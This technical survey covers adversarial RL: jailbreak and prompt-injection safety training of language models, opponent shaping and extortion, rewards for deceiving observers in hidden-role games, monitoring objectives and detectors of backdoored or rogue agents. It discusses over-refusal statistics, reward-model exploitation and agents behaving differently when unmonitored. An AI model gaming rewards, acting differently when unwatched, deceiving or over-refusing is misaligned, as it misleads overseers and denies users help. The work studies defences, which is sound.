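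A model that refuses too many harmless requests can still score well on tests that contain only harmful ones. On Llama, a version of AdvGame that used scores and a different learning algorithm cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 1.5%, but answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests. LifelongSA, another defence in the comparison, allowed 0.1% of the attacks and answered 11.2% of the harmless requests.

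Measured over-refusal also depends on the type of harmless request. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with more XSTest requests than the original model, so testing only harmless requests with alarming words would have missed its over-refusal. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case of the opposite pattern. After latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of rewriting requests, Llama answered 82.4% of harmless WildJailbreak requests but only 0.4% (one of 250) of the harmless XSTest requests.

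### Two models that cooperate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, replace the attacker with an adviser. In their method, WaltzRL, a conversation model answers a request and a feedback model labels the answer as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the answer is unsafe or over-refusing, the feedback model explains how to fix it and the conversation model tries again. WaltzRL deploys both models together, whereas Self-RedTeam and AdvGame deploy only the defender.

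The conversation model gets 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the improvement its advice produces,

$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_c(\text{revised answer}) - R_c(\text{first answer}),$$

where $R_c$ is the conversation model's reward. Advice that turns a refusal into a helpful answer earns 1, and advice that leaves a bad answer bad earns 0. The improvement counts only if the feedback model also labelled the first answer correctly.

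Zhang and colleagues intend this reward to penalise advice that makes an answer worse, but the condition on labels prevents that. An answer can get worse only if it was satisfactory to begin with. If the feedback model correctly labels such an answer as satisfactory, it gives no advice, and if it labels the answer wrongly, the improvement term does not count. In the first stage of training, the model still loses a separate accuracy reward for a wrong label. The second stage drops that reward, so unnecessary advice carries no penalty.

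Both models started as Llama 3.1 8B. WaltzRL lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%. It also lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless but sensitive requests, from 45.3% to 9.9%. The table averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests. Llama Guard is a separate filter that replaces suspicious answers with refusals.

| System | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
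|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original model with Llama Guard | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Conversation model trained alone, with Llama Guard | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two untrained models | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The filter made the models safer but increased over-refusal, because it can only block answers. Training the conversation model alone with the same reward produced most of WaltzRL's reduction in over-refusal. Adding the feedback model mainly lowered attack success further, from 12.2% to 3.7%. The feedback model gave advice on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, so it added little delay.

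WaltzRL's figures do not show that cooperation works better than competition. The three papers report success rates of 67.5%, 58.6% and 39.0% for WildJailbreak attacks on the same untrained Llama model, so their judges or test settings must differ considerably. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested WaltzRL on fixed sets of attacks. They did not train an attacker to get past both models, which an attacker would have to do.

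### Tests against new attackers

AdvGame's attacker provides one test of Self-RedTeam against an opponent it had not trained against. With ten attempts per harmful goal, the attacker succeeded on 40.9% of goals against the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen and 55.6% against the original model. It succeeded on 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender, but that defender had trained alongside it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders with another standard algorithm, GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable. They gave the attacker a head start and rewarded the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. The defenders were competitive on safety and kept their general usefulness. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent remedies did not fix this.

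In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They trained one attacker against many defenders, because an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies. To earn its reward, a defender must resist the attack and finish the user's original task, so it cannot succeed by refusing to work.

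OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a scenario held out from training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and a set of earlier human-written attacks all failed. On other held-out attacks and tasks, the rate at which GPT-5.6 defended successfully ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although some of the recorded failures were scoring errors.

GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 by trying them out, but it had not trained against the finished model. The Go attackers were most effective after training against a finished model, so the 4% figure may understate what a new attacker could achieve.

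## Rewarding an agent for learning about its opponents

An agent can defend or attack better if it knows where its opponent is and what the opponent is likely to do. In most of the experiments so far, agents learned this only as a by-product of training on other rewards. A designer can instead reward an agent for becoming less uncertain, or build a prediction of the opponent's behaviour into the training objective.

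### Beliefs and entropy

In a partially observed game, an agent can keep a belief $b$, which gives a probability $b(z)$ to each possible value $z$ of something it cannot see, such as an opponent's position or intentions. After an observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(z) = \frac{P(o \mid z)\, b(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(o \mid z')\, b(z')}.$$

Suppose a guard believes there is a 0.1 probability that a stranger is hostile. The stranger then approaches, which hostile strangers do 60% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time. The guard's probability that the stranger is hostile rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25.

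The uncertainty in a belief is its entropy,

$$H(b) = -\sum_z b(z) \log_2 b(z).$$

Entropy is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when the agent is certain, as *Guiding drones by information gain* (2024) explains. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. To reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty, a designer can use the objective

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_t + \beta\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] \Big)\Big].$$

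Here $r_t$ can be a defensive reward, such as −1 for a break-in, or an aggressive one, such as +1 for disabling a rival. The weight $\beta$ sets the reward per bit of information. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to $\beta[H(b_0) - H(b_T)]$. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the final entropy depends on the agent's actions, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

The guard in the example would lose reward for noticing a warning sign. It was fairly confident before the stranger approached, so the approach raises its entropy from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. It still gains reward on average, because it becomes more certain when the stranger stays away.

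Another option is to reward the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new beliefs, which is never negative. *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots handling jointed objects, argues against using this divergence because it rewards any large change in belief, even an uninformative one. For example, an agent whose belief kept swinging between 90% and 10% would receive about 2.5 bits of reward per swing without becoming any more certain. The entropy reward penalizes a temporary rise in uncertainty, but the agent can recover the loss later.

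Uncertainty about a moving target's position grows between observations, so *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) compares entropy just before and just after each sensor reading. The reward is zero when no sensor could have observed the target.

### When information has no value

An entropy reward treats all information as equally useful. Suppose an attack is equally likely at four sites arranged in a square, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The defender can protect only A or B. Before choosing, it can make one of three scans:

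| Scan | What it reveals | Average information | Chance of a successful defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 bits | 1/4 |
| Column | Whether the attack is at A or C, or at B or D | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Row | Whether the attack is at A or B, or at C or D | 1 bit | 1/4 |
| Lower sites | Whether the attack is at C, at D or at neither | 1.5 bits | 1/4 |

After a column scan, the defender protects whichever of A and B is in the identified column and succeeds half the time. A row scan also halves the number of possible sites, but it doesn't help the defender choose between A and B. The lower-site scan provides the most information of the three, but it doesn't help with that choice either. If a successful defence earns 1 point, an agent with $\beta$ above 0.5 would choose the lower-site scan over the column scan.

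The value of information measures how much an observation improves the agent's decision:

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a].$$

This value is 1/4 for the column scan and zero for the other two. The defender should scan only if the value exceeds the payoff lost by scanning.

The ordinary return already includes the value of information, because an agent that scans usefully earns more later. A separate entropy reward therefore mainly helps the agent learn when the benefit of a scan comes so late that the agent struggles to connect it to the scan. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward may also lead the agent to collect useless information.

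The value of information also depends on the opponent. An attacker that knew which sites the defender could protect would always choose C or D, and none of the scans would help.

### Testing information rewards by removing them

*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an entropy reward in Lux AI Season 3, a game in which two teams of spaceships compete on a partly hidden map. The teams play five matches under the same hidden rules, so what an agent learns early can help it later. The paper's agent, HORIZON, receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about these rules and about which map tiles score points. The bonus shrinks with each match because the agent has less time left to use what it learns.

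Without the information reward, HORIZON's win rate fell from 72% to 66%. Its improvement between the first and fifth matches halved, from 16 to 8 percentage points, as one would expect if the reward helps the agent gather knowledge for later use. Shih and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so some of the difference could be due to variation between training runs.

HORIZON uses a classifier, separate from the bonus, to estimate its opponent's type. It uses the estimate to mix four policies, which specialise in aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic play. Removing this component reduced match wins to 68%, so knowing about the opponent seems to have helped. But the bonus does not reward HORIZON for learning about its opponent, so the experiment does not show whether such a reward would help more.

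Searches without an opponent give similar results. In *CIG-RL* (2026), an agent uses noisy measurements to locate the source of a release. Removing its information reward lowered its success rate, and also removing a curiosity bonus lowered it further. *Combining Deep Architectures for Information Gain estimation and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the simple rule of always taking the action with the largest immediate reduction in entropy worked surprisingly well for exploring a field. Entropy suits this task because the goal is to map the field, whereas a defender benefits from information only if it leads to better protection.

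*Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to rewarding knowledge of an opponent. In its pursuit game, one agent has to infer the costs that guide its pursuer's movements. The agent's planner includes an information term with weight $\lambda$, and at $\lambda = 0$ the agent learns only from what it happens to see. The hypothesis is that the term speeds up this learning, but faster learning would not necessarily make the agent better at escaping.

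Agents can also learn to search without any information reward. In *Pursuit-Evasion for Car-like Robots with Sensor Constraints* (2024), the pursuer cannot always see the evader, unlike defenders in standard reach-avoid games. It gains a fixed reward for a capture and loses the same amount if time runs out. At every other step, it receives a small penalty that grows with its distance from the evader. The simulator calculates this penalty from the true distance even when the evader is out of sight, so during training the pursuer benefits from guessing correctly where the evader has gone. The pursuer lost almost every early episode but began to win after a few thousand, until the evader developed counter-strategies.

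### Following a person while a rival interferes

A surveillance reward can also pay an agent for keeping a target in view. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoMaTrack*, trained a four-legged robot to follow a person identified by a written description. At distance $d$ from the person, the tracker receives

$$w \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{d - 2.25}{0.75}\Big)^2\right),$$

which is highest at 2.25 metres. It also gains reward for facing the person, staying in a safe following zone and completing the episode, and it pays penalties for collisions and for losing the person.

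During competitive training, a rival robot follows the same person. The rival's distance reward peaks at 1.25 metres, so it approaches more aggressively and may block the tracker's path or view. The tracker's reward has an extra term that discourages it from getting too close to the rival.

The rival interferes with the tracker as a side effect of competing for the same space. It gains nothing directly from the tracker's failure, and both robots can collect their full distance rewards at once when the rival is 1.25 metres from the person and the tracker is 2.25 metres away.

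Both robots started from a model trained on demonstrations. The table compares that model with versions trained further, either alone or with a rival.

| Training | Success (%) | Tracking rate (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 88.2 | 85.4 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 89.5 | 88.0 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a rival | 92.1 | 90.3 | 0.9 |

The last row matches CoMaTrack's results on a standard test with no rival, so the table apparently shows that competitive training improved ordinary tracking. With a rival, CoMaTrack succeeded in 85.0% of episodes, compared with 42.4% for an earlier model, Uni-NaVid. Most of that gap has little to do with the rival, because Uni-NaVid succeeded in only 53.3% without one. The comparison also leaves out the versions trained without a rival, so it does not show how much competitive training helps a tracker resist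 interference.

Liu and colleagues found that a competing rival improved the tracker more than a stationary one did. They are inconsistent about a rival that moved at random. They report in the results section that it made the tracker worse, but in the conclusion they rank it above the stationary rival.

### Predicting how an opponent will learn

Opponent modelling means predicting what another agent will do. One method fits a policy to the opponent's past actions by choosing the parameters that make those actions most likely:

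$$\hat\theta_2 = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{2,t} \mid s_t).$$

The agent can then play a best response to the predicted policy. But an opponent that is also learning will change its policy in response to what the agent does.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, took this into account with a method known as LOLA. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' policy parameters, an ordinary or "naive" learner improves $J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent improves its return after the opponent's next learning step:

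$$J_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} J_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The agent's reward stays the same. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can choose a policy that influences what the opponent learns. This is opponent shaping, the technique that Rational Policy Gradient uses to steer its adversaries.

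The method's best-known test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability $k$ after the opponent cooperates, and always defects after the opponent defects. The opponent cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Their long-run average payoffs are

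$$J_1 = -2 + (2-k)q, \qquad J_2 = -2 + (2k-1)q.$$

A naive agent treats $q$ as fixed, so it lowers $k$ to zero, and the opponent learns to defect. But if $k$ is above 0.5, the opponent gains by cooperating more. With $q = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an agent that accounts for the opponent's next step does best at $k = 0.75$.

The same foresight can lead to exploitation. If the opponent eventually learns to cooperate in every round, the agent's payoff is $-k$, so the agent does best with $k$ just above 0.5. At $k = 0.6$, the agent gets −0.6 and the opponent gets −1.8. This is extortion, because the opponent is better off cooperating but the agent takes most of the benefit. At $k = 1$, the agent plays tit-for-tat, copying the opponent's last move, and both get −1.

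Two extortionate agents do badly against each other. If both use $k = 0.6$, each returns only 60% of the other's cooperation, and cooperation dies out. Each could then gain by cooperating more, so trying to extort each other can push both towards cooperation.

In the original experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and usually learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so LOLA took the larger share of the gains from cooperation. In the Coin Game, where picking up a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters. The figure was about 60% when they had to model each other from observed actions.

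### When shaping leads to cooperation

LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, but *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), or POLA, makes LOLA less sensitive to how the policies are parameterised. *LOQA* (2024) predicts the opponent's behaviour from estimates of each action's value to the opponent.

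Other methods optimise over a longer horizon. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats each episode as one move in a larger game. Its agent, M-FOS, chooses a policy for the next episode, and the opponent then learns from that episode. M-FOS is trained to maximise its total return over many such rounds. It learned to extort naive learners. When training gradually replaced the naive learners with copies of M-FOS, the agents learned to cooperate.

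*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why the training opponents matter so much. Naive learners give an agent a reason to extort, which leads it away from constant defection. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which pushes it towards cooperation. Groups containing both kinds of opponent learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents defected.

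This also explains why LOLA agents cooperate. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, its model of the opponent is still close to the real opponent, which is another LOLA agent. When Meulemans and colleagues made the agents look many steps ahead, each modeled the other as a naive learner that was easy to shape, and both did badly because they tried to extort each other.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without an explicit model of the opponent's learning. The agents played half their episodes against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They learned to cooperate when they had to work out from the opponent's moves which kind they faced, but learned to defect when they were told who the opponent was.

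More information therefore left both agents worse off, which cannot happen to a single agent that uses its information optimally in a fixed environment. In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that has to adapt during an episode can be influenced, which gives its opponent a reason to offer cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent from the start has less need to adapt.

### A tournament of shaping methods

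Many shaping methods need access to the opponent's policy or rewards. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUOS, which learns a rule for updating its policy from its own experience alone. The paper compared DUOS with earlier methods, including SHAPER, a simpler relative of M-FOS with a single network that remembers past episodes. In the table, the best entrant in each game scores 1 and the worst scores 0. LOLA and POLA had to model their opponents from observed actions.

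| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| LOLA | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – |
| POLA | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum guessing game, and in the stag hunt both players do best by hunting together. In Chicken, where the players crash if neither yields, naive learners beat most of the methods that try to shape an opponent's learning. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, which they could force to yield, and they crashed when they met opponents that refused.

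DUOS exploited naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, but this is weak evidence that self-interest alone leads to cooperation. When copies played each other in training, Lee and colleagues rewarded each with the average of their two returns, so the objective favoured cooperation. In the Coin Game, DUOS's rule was almost identical to ordinary learning, and its score there does not reflect shaping.

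### Influencing beliefs and language models

Some methods for games with hidden roles also reward an agent directly for deceiving others about its role. Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM) gives the agent a reward of $-\log \rho$ for each action, where $\rho$ is the action's probability given the agent's true role divided by the probability an observer would expect. If a spy takes an action that is twice as likely for a spy as the observer would expect, its reward falls by $\log 2$. Like an entropy reward, BBM rewards a change in belief whether or not the change is useful.

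*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method that uses the game's reward to determine which beliefs to encourage. D-BOS predicts how an agent's actions will change observers' beliefs over several steps, then favours actions that lead to beliefs with high expected return. The agent can therefore hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies.

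In the hidden-role game Avalon, the best version of D-BOS won 55.7% of games, compared with 34.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.3% for BBM. D-BOS's advantage over ordinary learning is well outside the reported uncertainty, but BBM's disadvantage relative to ordinary learning is not. In a more visually complex game, D-BOS won 20.5% of games when looking three steps ahead but only 6.6% when looking five steps ahead, perhaps because errors in the predicted beliefs accumulated. All these tests used opponents that had trained alongside the agent.

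*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied shaping to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy of the model updated its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after several episodes and learned to maximise its total return across them.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
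| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper when both cooperate | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The method was the same in every game, so the payoffs determined whether the shaper exploited its opponent or helped it. In the stag hunt, the shaper could earn the most only by getting its opponent to hunt with it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it earned more by defecting while keeping its opponent cooperative.

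The exploited opponent's payoff of 0.10 is below the 1.00 it could have got by always defecting. A fully rational opponent would not have accepted this, since even the victim of extortion in the earlier example does better by cooperating. The opponent may have almost stopped trying defection during training and so never learned that it would give a higher payoff. The shaper may therefore have exploited a weakness in how its opponent learned, as well as the incentives of the game.

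## Detecting an attacker and changing behaviour in response

Detecting a hostile agent helps only if it changes how the system behaves. A designer who adds a monitor, a process that watches agents and reports abnormal behaviour, must decide how to weigh monitoring against the ordinary task. The designer can add a monitoring score to the task score, require a minimum amount of monitoring, rank monitoring above the task, or leave the task objective unchanged and switch to another policy after an alarm.

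### A weighted sum

Let $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected task return and $J_{\text{mon}}(\pi)$ its expected score for monitoring, such as the share of time it spends watching an entrance. The weighted sum is

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + w\,J_{\text{mon}}(\pi), \qquad w > 0.$$

No other policy can beat the one with the highest weighted sum on one score without doing worse on the other. But the designer cannot tell from the weight how much monitoring the agent will do, and for some requirements no weight produces a policy that meets them.

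*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small patrol example. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing at random between its two available moves.

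Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step in either region earns $w$. If $w$ is below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step, which leaves half its time for the two regions together. If $w$ is above 1, it stays forever in the first region it enters. If $w$ equals 1, all policies earn the same, so the reward does not favour the right one. If the regions have different weights, the agent ignores the less valuable region.

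### A constraint with a multiplier

The designer can instead state the requirement directly:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{mon}}(\pi) \ge c.$$

A common way to solve this is to let the weight adjust itself. The agent maximises $J_{\text{task}} + \lambda (J_{\text{mon}} - c)$ for a while, and the algorithm then updates the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

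$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \hat{J}_{\text{mon}})\}.$$

Here $\hat{J}_{\text{mon}}$ is the amount of monitoring the agent actually did and $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises when the agent monitors less than the limit requires and falls when it monitors more. In the patrol, each region has its own multiplier. With $\eta = 0.3$, a region's multiplier rises by 0.1 if the agent doesn't visit it during a period, and falls by 0.05 if the agent spends half the period there.

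Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers meets every requirement in the long run and earns close to the best possible average task reward. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy exceeds all the requirements. The guarantee applies only to the run as a whole, because individual policies within it can fail. In the patrol, the agent keeps alternating between policies that each neglect something, so stopping training and deploying the latest policy might produce an agent that never visits one of the regions. The researchers therefore include the multipliers in the agent's observations and keep updating them after deployment. Even then, the agent meets the requirement only on average, and an intruder could use the long gaps between visits.

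Multiplier methods rely on strong duality, meaning that with the right multiplier, the adjusted problem has the same best value as the constrained one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved this for ordinary expected returns. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) extended it to teams whose members see only part of the state, if some policy stays strictly within the limits.

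Strong duality can fail for robust objectives. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states and two actions. The task and the constraint each have their own worst-case environment, so the usual proof no longer applies. A designer who wants good worst-case performance and a guaranteed level of monitoring therefore cannot rely on a Lagrange multiplier to find the best permitted policy. The paper proposes an algorithm that works without one.

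### A strict order of priorities

With a strict order, the agent first finds the policies that monitor best and then picks the one among them with the highest task return:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{mon}}} J_{\text{task}}(\pi), \qquad \Pi_{\text{mon}} = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{mon}}(\pi).$$

No amount of task reward can then make up for a lapse in monitoring. But the agent will also give up any amount of task reward for a tiny improvement in monitoring. In the patrol, an agent that puts total watching time first never returns to the base.

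Capping the monitoring score at $c$ avoids this, because the agent can turn to the task once its score reaches $c$. If the limit is achievable, the result is the same as with a constraint. Otherwise, the agent gets as close as it can. Learned estimates of two policies' scores are almost never exactly equal, so the designer also has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

### A switch after an alarm

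A switch leaves the task objective unchanged and adds a rule for choosing between two policies:

$$\pi_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{task}} & \text{if } D(h_t) \le \tau, \\ \pi_{\text{cautious}} & \text{if } D(h_t) > \tau. \end{cases}$$

$D(h_t)$ is a suspicion score based on the history so far, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Until the first alarm, the agent performs exactly as well as it would without the detector, apart from the computation needed to run it. The designer can also train and test the two policies separately.

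After an alarm, the cautious policy has to start from wherever the task policy left off. In a reach-avoid game, switching to a perfect defender is useless if the attacker has already crossed the barrier. The switching rule also depends entirely on the detector. SpaceR's air hockey controller switched according to the score, which it could compute from goals, but hostility is much harder to infer.

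### Paying an agent to catch intruders

A defender rewarded for each intruder it catches can gain by letting intruders in. Suppose it gets 2 points for every intrusion it catches and loses 1 for every intrusion it suffers, caught or not. If it closes the only way in, it scores 0. If it leaves the way open and catches nine of the ten intruders who enter, it scores 18 − 10 = 8.

If the defender receives a reward of $b$ for each intruder it catches and a penalty of $k$ for each intrusion, and it catches a fraction $d$ of intruders, it gains by letting intruders in whenever $bd > k$. Keeping $b$ below $k$ removes this incentive, because catching an intruder then recovers only part of the penalty. Rewarding the defender for correct classifications has a different problem, because if 1% of agents are hostile, a defender that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

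Occasional checks of the true outcome can correct a misleading reward. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), the learner sees a cheap but possibly biased score and can pay to verify the real result. If $m$ is the result that a model predicts, $Y$ is the real result and the learner checks a random fraction $q$ of cases, a standard correction is

$$\hat{Y} = m + \frac{v}{q}\,(Y - m),$$

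where $v$ is 1 for a checked case and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer is worthless but the model predicts 0.9, and the learner checks 5% of cases. The answer earns 0.9 when unchecked and −17.1 when checked, which averages to zero. It therefore doesn't pay to fool the model, even though most cases go unchecked.

Wang tested this by training a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that it could exploit. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when training used only the reward model, but reached 0.98 when the learner verified 5% of answers, the same as when it verified all of them. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, though, and verifying that a network contains no hidden intruder would be much harder.

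Some verification may be unavoidable. Wang considers two worlds that look identical to the learner, but where a success in one is a failure in the other. A policy's success rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%, so without verification the learner cannot guarantee a success rate above 50% in both.

### Rewards that appear only under supervision

An agent may also see its reward only while a monitor is on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a human supervisor who scores an agent and then leaves. The agent stops receiving scores, but its task is the same and the hidden rewards still count towards its true return.

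An agent that treated missing rewards as zero would learn to behave differently when unmonitored. Suppose a shortcut saves a guard 0.2 points of effort but carries a penalty of 1, which the guard sees only when the monitor is on. With the monitor off, the guard would take the shortcut and record a gain of 0.2, although its true return would fall by 0.8.

In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch the monitor on and off with a button, but it receives a penalty while the monitor is on. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and collect the reward without seeing it. This works if the agent already knows where the reward is, but during learning the penalty discourages it from finding out.

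Some rewards may never be visible. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm makes the agent explore enough to find the rewards that the monitor can reveal, then assume the worst about the rest. In their illustration, the agent chooses gold bars over a path that leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent's objective is robust, with an uncertainty set that contains every reward consistent with what the agent has seen. In their model, the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it, so the model does not cover an attacker that falsifies the monitor's reports.

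### How four detectors work

In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) looks for Byzantine agents among traffic lights that share information with their neighbours. Byzantine agents keep operating but behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The detector sorts observations into eight kinds of situation and records how each light moves from one combination of situation and action to the next. A light stuck on one phase has an unusually simple record. The detector adds statistics about each light's use of its communication links, then ranks the lights by how easily random splits of the data separate them from the others.

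*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) presents PPR, a detector for any change in conditions, hostile or not. PPR uses only the team's returns. It averages the returns from the last eight episodes, measures how abruptly that average changes and tests whether the ten latest measurements differ from earlier ones. In the test task, one agent tells another which landmark to approach. The researchers changed either the reward or the landmarks' colours halfway through training.

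A backdoored agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a particular series of moves by an opponent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. The model is less certain about behaviour unlike anything in those episodes, and PolicyGuard uses this uncertainty as its suspicion score. To score a step before the episode is over, PolicyGuard joins the history so far to the endings of recorded episodes.

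AcMAS, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), monitors teams of language models through their activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. It averages the activations from normal runs, scaled to length 1, to get a reference $\mu$. An agent with activation $h$ then has the suspicion score

$$\delta = 1 - \Big\langle \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},\, \mu \Big\rangle,$$

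and AcMAS flags it when $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. This requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot protect agents that run on a closed commercial model.

The table lists one test for each detector. AUC is the probability that a random hostile case gets a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector and test | Detection | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
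| BARD-MARL: 100 traffic lights, 10 stuck on one phase | AUC 0.98; 7.6 of 10 found on average | 2.4 of 90 normal lights | Until the test run ends |
| PPR: reward changes during training | Found in all 3 runs | 10.7 in the 20,000 episodes before the change | 251 episodes |
| PolicyGuard: recent backdoor attack in Pong | AUC 0.84; 75% of triggered steps | 10% of normal steps | Scores each step as it happens |
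| AcMAS: disguised malicious prompts | AUC 0.99; 95% of compromised agents | 4% of normal agents | About 3 milliseconds |

The traffic result is one of BARD-MARL's best. Across all attacks, the same version averaged an AUC of 0.73 with 100 traffic lights and 0.58 with 25. On the 100-light grid, a simple check for unusual observations did better when the attack inverted sensor readings or added noise to them. Murimi also gave the detector the number of compromised lights, which an operator would not know.

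PPR took 251 and 262 episodes to flag the two kinds of change. A simpler version, which skips the step that measures abrupt movements, took only 104 and 52, but it also raised about 300 alarms before each change, or one every 67 episodes. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would have a similar delay, so the simpler version's speed is weak evidence that it detected the changes. PPR's delays are better evidence, because it raised an alarm only about once every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes before the change. There were only three runs for each kind of change, and the researchers seem to have chosen PPR's settings using some of the same runs.

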